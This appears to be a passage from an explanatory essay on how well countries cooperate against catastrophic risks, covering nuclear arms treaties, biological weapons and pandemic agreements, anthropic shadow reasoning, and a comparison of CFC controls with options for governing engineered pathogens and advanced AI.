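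Treaties have only partly succeeded in banning nuclear tests. A 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

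Yet its monitoring network already works, and most countries behave as if the treaty were in force. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear weapon between mid-1998 and the end of 2025. A country that tests risks condemnation and may prompt rivals to test too, while countries with advanced weapons can learn much of what they need from computer simulations. In February 2026, however, an American diplomat accused China of testing in secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

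New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia also stopped sharing the required data in 2023, but both sides said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Each could still watch the other by satellite, and neither needed more weapons to deter an attack.

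Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump wants a treaty that includes China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks on a replacement had not begun by the end of September. China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first, since it has just over 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

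A third country makes an agreement harder even if nobody wants a war. Suppose the United States insisted on having as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on having as many as the United States. Both demands could be met only if China had no warheads.

On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no deadline or format for the talks (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same statement in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with preparing the way for two major arms treaties, in 1987 and 1991. The five oldest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, but the next month Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine and threatened countries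 that might intervene.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. Arms control treaties and the end of the Cold War probably both contributed. The remaining weapons could still kill an enormous number of people, so this reduction is a much less complete success than the near-disappearance of CFCs.

### Biological weapons and pandemics

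The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Many governments thought they would lose little by giving these weapons up. The United States had already abandoned its own in 1969, partly because it judged them less useful than its nuclear arsenal.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch determined cheats and might expose commercial and military secrets.

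Inspectors have done better with chemical weapons. By 2023, they had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes, the entire stock that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. But Syria kept some chemical weapons secret and used them after joining. Pathogens are harder to control than poisons because someone can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. Even perfect inspections of government facilities could miss a small group working elsewhere.

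According to the WHO, its member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement deals mainly with preparing for and responding to outbreaks. Its most difficult part is an unfinished annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and would receive access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them.

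Each side currently has a reason not to share. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. In a pandemic, a country with vaccine factories is tempted to keep the vaccines, since its voters will want the first doses. The agreement would have participating manufacturers offer the WHO about 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, including at least 10 per cent of production as a donation. These terms come from Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is hostile to the agreement.

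Countries can't sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they finish its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed their first deadline in May 2026, and talks in November ended without a final text. They now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it could take effect. The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

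The agreement has had no measurable result so far. Even a finished annex would do more to limit the damage from a pandemic than to stop someone from starting one.

### How good is humanity at coordination?

Optimists can point to the recovering ozone layer, the eradication of smallpox, and eight decades without a nuclear attack as proof that governments cooperate when the danger is serious. Pessimists reply that most of these successes were cheap. Cutting CFCs cost the United States less than a hundredth of what it gained, and the ratio was similar for eradicating smallpox.

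A treaty can make restraint less expensive. CFC substitutes became cheaper once companies knew they could sell them everywhere. Some countries have also given up a great deal. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs around 1990. In the 1990s, Ukraine transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, though it had never fully controlled them. In return it received promises of security, which Russia later broke. Ukraine's experience may make other countries less willing to disarm.

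The low cost of past agreements matters less as an objection when the proposed precaution is also cheap. Past successes are good evidence that countries could jointly fund disease surveillance, but poor evidence that they would give up a technology worth trillions. Although people cooperate better than other animals, and better than they did a century ago, surviving a particular danger may require more cooperation than they can manage.

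Pessimists also argue that luck deserves some of the credit. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, is said to have talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

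Nobody knows how close these incidents came to causing a war. If five such incidents each had a 10 per cent chance of causing one, the world had only a 59 per cent chance of getting through all five. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the world had a 95 per cent chance. Arkhipov's and Petrov's judgment is hardly evidence that governments had solved the problem by agreement. Optimists can fairly say, though, that the two men were among the safeguards, and that most officers in their position would not want to start a nuclear war either.

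### A record that only survivors can write

Historians can study failed treaties and lost wars, but nobody would be left to study a failure that caused extinction. Every civilisation that looks back will therefore find that it has survived, even if most civilisations go extinct. This is survivorship bias, and Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call its effect on estimates of extinction risk the "anthropic shadow".

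Suppose that in each of 1,000 worlds like ours, two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, as the United States and Russia have. To make the bias as strong as possible, suppose also that any nuclear war would kill everyone.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Worlds at the start | Worlds that survive 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | about 463 |
| 5% | 500 | about 10 |

If we are equally likely to live in any of the surviving worlds, we can be 98 per cent confident that ours is one of the safer ones. Some people object that our survival is no evidence of this, because we couldn't have observed anything else. On their view, we should remain 50 per cent confident.

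The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example counts against this objection. If 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect they missed on purpose, even though a dead prisoner couldn't have wondered about it. So survival seems to be evidence of safety. But it is weak evidence against moderate dangers, because our record is compatible with a risk that would probably kill us within a century. With an annual risk of 1 per cent, a world has a 46 per cent chance of surviving 77 years, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next 100.

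Survivorship bias also matters less for nuclear war than the example suggests, because people would probably survive most nuclear wars. If one had happened since 1945, someone alive today would almost certainly know about it. The bias is strongest for catastrophes that would kill everybody, such as the release of a sufficiently deadly engineered pathogen or loss of control over a superintelligent AI. But people have only recently become able to cause those disasters, if they can at all, so there is little history for the bias to distort.

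### Do the largest risks resemble CFCs?

Successful agreements were easier to reach where countries gave up little by restraining themselves, could see others cheating, and lost something by staying out. A warning before the damage became irreversible also helped. The ozone hole appeared over Antarctica while most of the ozone layer was still intact. The table compares CFCs with three dangers that could be existential.

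| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a country gives up by showing restraint | Cheap chemicals with good substitutes | Some protection against rivals | Some research and commercial freedom | Possibly enormous wealth and military power |
| How others could detect cheating | Air samples | Satellites and inspectors | With difficulty | Monitoring of chips and large data centres |
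| What a country could lose by staying out | Trade with members | Allies, trade and civilian nuclear technology | Access to DNA and equipment | Access to advanced chips |
| Possible warning before disaster | The ozone hole | Crises and false alarms | Smaller outbreaks | Smaller accidents |

Some precautions against engineered pathogens most resemble the Montreal Protocol. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. The checks are cheap compared with the harm a pandemic could do. Governments could agree to let their companies trade DNA and the machines that make it only with countries that require the same checks. A company in a country outside the agreement would lose foreign customers. But the agreement would work only while a few countries made most of the equipment, and it wouldn't reveal a secret government laboratory.

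As with CFCs, a few suppliers dominate an essential part of the trade in advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A group of countries that included the main suppliers could sell chips only to countries that accepted limits on dangerous AI development. Excluded countries would have a strong reason to join, but also to build their own chip industries, as China is doing. A country that expected AI to bring it lasting military dominance might accept almost any loss of trade. The voluntary American accord and the dialogue with China include no such trade restrictions.

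Nuclear weapons have no harmless substitute, and most countries that own them would not give them up for any payment. Nuclear treaties worked best when they limited the number of weapons or stopped new countries from getting them, because existing owners could then keep most of their protection. Similar limits could reduce the danger from AI if slightly less capable systems brought nearly the same benefits. They would help much less against the deadliest engineered pathogens, because everyone would still be exposed even if each country kept only one.
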